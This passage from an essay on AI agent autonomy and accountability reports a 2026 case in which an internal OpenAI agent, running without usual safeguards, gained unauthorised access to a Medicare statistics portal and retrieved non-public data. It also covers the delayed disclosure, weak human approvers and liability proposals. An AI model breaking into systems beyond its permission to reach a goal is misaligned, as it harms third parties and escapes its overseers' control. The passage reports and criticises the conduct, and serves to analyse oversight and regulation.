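- Checking the result took much less effort than producing it.
- The check came before anybody relied on the result.
- Failed attempts did no harm.

Programming meets these conditions fairly often, since a developer can run and review the code before release. Anthropic observes that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

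METR's November report covered some work of this kind. According to Faisal, METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. So agents are improving at this work too. But experts checked the designs by reading each one, which doesn't take less time as agents get faster.

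The last condition fails whenever an action cannot be undone. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents running on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. But at that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions during a long task would take four irreversible ones on average, and a user who reads only the final summary would learn of them too late to stop them.

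Checking the result can also miss how the agent got it.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and texts that the government tabled in the Australian parliament.

The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and retrieved public and non-public data. It also read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence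 of access to patient records or personal information.

A report on medical spending that used these data could have been accurate, and someone who checked only the report would have found nothing wrong.

| Date | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of billions of past runs | 54 |
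| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI had the logs that Shneiderman recommends, and they were good enough to reveal one break-in among billions of runs. But nobody found the entry for almost eight weeks, the same weakness as in the Lion Air case. For the next four weeks, OpenAI knew about the hole in the portal and the agency did not. That is harder to excuse, because anyone else who found the hole could presumably have used it too.

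The government was also slow. The warning went unnoticed for about 36 hours and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The chain of officials who are supposed to report upwards performed poorly, but this accounts for only a tenth of the delay.

### Who answered for it?

Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, described the breach in a speech to the United Nations in late September. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". He complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026), which also reports possible breaches of three other government systems. Kobie (2026) quotes his criticism of the delay in the headline *Australian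 prime minister says it took 'way too long'*.

The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans an AI safety law for 2027. OpenAI explained what its agent had done and offered to brief the agency. So the company answered for the breach in the sense that it gave an account of it and took criticism from a head of government, but none of this amounts to liability.

The responsible organisation is at least easy to identify. Like Uber in Tempe, OpenAI built and ran the system, and removed or left out the safeguards. But there was no driver or outside user to share the blame, and there is no sign that anyone was watching at the time.

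It is fair to hold OpenAI responsible for letting an agent search the open internet for data without the usual safeguards, because it seems to have been foreseeable that such an agent might go somewhere it had no permission to go. Matthias might still see a responsibility gap, since nobody at OpenAI could have predicted an attack on this particular portal, but the company needed only to foresee the general risk.

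Criminal law is harder to apply, as it was with autonomous weapons. Hacking offences usually require that a person intended to access a system without permission, and nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agent to break into Medicare.

The agent also failed the Delft philosophers' tracking condition. Its behaviour responded to the wish for data on medical spending but not to the rule against breaking into other people's computers, though both were relevant human reasons. A human researcher who could not get data from one agency would normally have phoned somebody or given up.

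### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that the more control people hand over to an agent, the greater the risk to people. They conclude that the most autonomous agents, which write and run their own code without human constraints, are not worth that risk. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people found the mistake by comparing different warning systems. They would accept agents that are less autonomous and leave people some control.

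The Medicare breach supports them. Anthropic's data complicate the link between autonomy and risk, though. Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar agent actions from 1 to 10 on both:

| What the agent did | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the health of a computer system | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sent meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Retrieved patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moved reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

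An agent that sends reminders all day without supervision is less dangerous than a closely directed laboratory agent that handles sodium. An AI model assigned these rough scores, and some of the actions may have been simulated. The scores also compare different jobs, so Mitchell and colleagues can reply that, for any one job, an agent that decides more for itself is riskier, and that nobody would want the laboratory agent to score 8 for autonomy. That reply is convincing, but it is a better argument for limiting autonomy in dangerous jobs than for banning it everywhere.

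Xu is less strict and would let agents start actions on their own if people keep the final authority. The Medicare agent shows that this authority has little effect when nobody is there to use it.

### Levels of autonomy

Others would set an agent's autonomy job by job. In 2025, K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed five levels of autonomy, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the agent throughout, while an observer can only watch and stop it. They treat the level as a choice for designers, so a very capable agent can still work at a low level of autonomy. Hospital staff might act as observers when a model sorts stock orders and as operators when the same model changes prescriptions.

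Like Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the levels are too crude for an agent that does several things. They also assume that people can fill the roles. The experiment with the testers gives reason to doubt this for the approver, at least one who has to approve every command.

A regulator could require approval only for irreversible actions. At Anthropic's average rate, this would cut 1,000 requests to eight and tire the reviewer less. But even early in a session, the testers let through about 83 percent of the dangerous commands, so reducing the number of requests would not be enough by itself. A request that describes the consequences, as a plan does, might get more attention than a line of code, though nobody has shown this for dangerous commands.

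Anthropic opposes laws that require approval of every action, and thinks the test should be whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene effectively. Its own data support its opposition to such laws. The test it proposes is reasonable but vague, like the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a company that sells agents has an interest in keeping it vague. A regulator could make the test more definite by planting a harmful action and measuring how often the supervisor stops it in time.

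### Liability for developers

The remaining proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would let developers decide how much autonomy to give their agents. The Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The draft is one of three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which is law.

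The case for it is strongest when the victim is a stranger. Services Australia never agreed to deal with OpenAI's agent and had no say in its safeguards. The developer trains the model, tests it and can change it. A user who asks for a summary of medical spending has no reason to expect a break-in. A rule that covers unintended actions would also avoid the problem of intent in criminal law.

Holding the developer responsible is less obviously fair when someone else runs the agent. Suppose a shop gives an agent blanket approval and access to its customers' bank details, ignores the developer's warnings, and the agent sends the details to the wrong people. The shop controlled the access and the supervision, so it should be responsible for at least part of the harm. If the developer had to pay for all of it, the shop would have less reason to be careful, and the developer might leave the market,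 as many suppliers of implant polymer did. Dividing responsibility by what each party controlled, which suited the Tempe case, would work here too, though a court would need the agent's logs to do it.

Liability also depends on someone discovering the incident. Services Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI searched its old runs and told the agency. A developer that expects to pay for what it finds has a reason not to search, unless the law also requires it to look for incidents and report them promptly.
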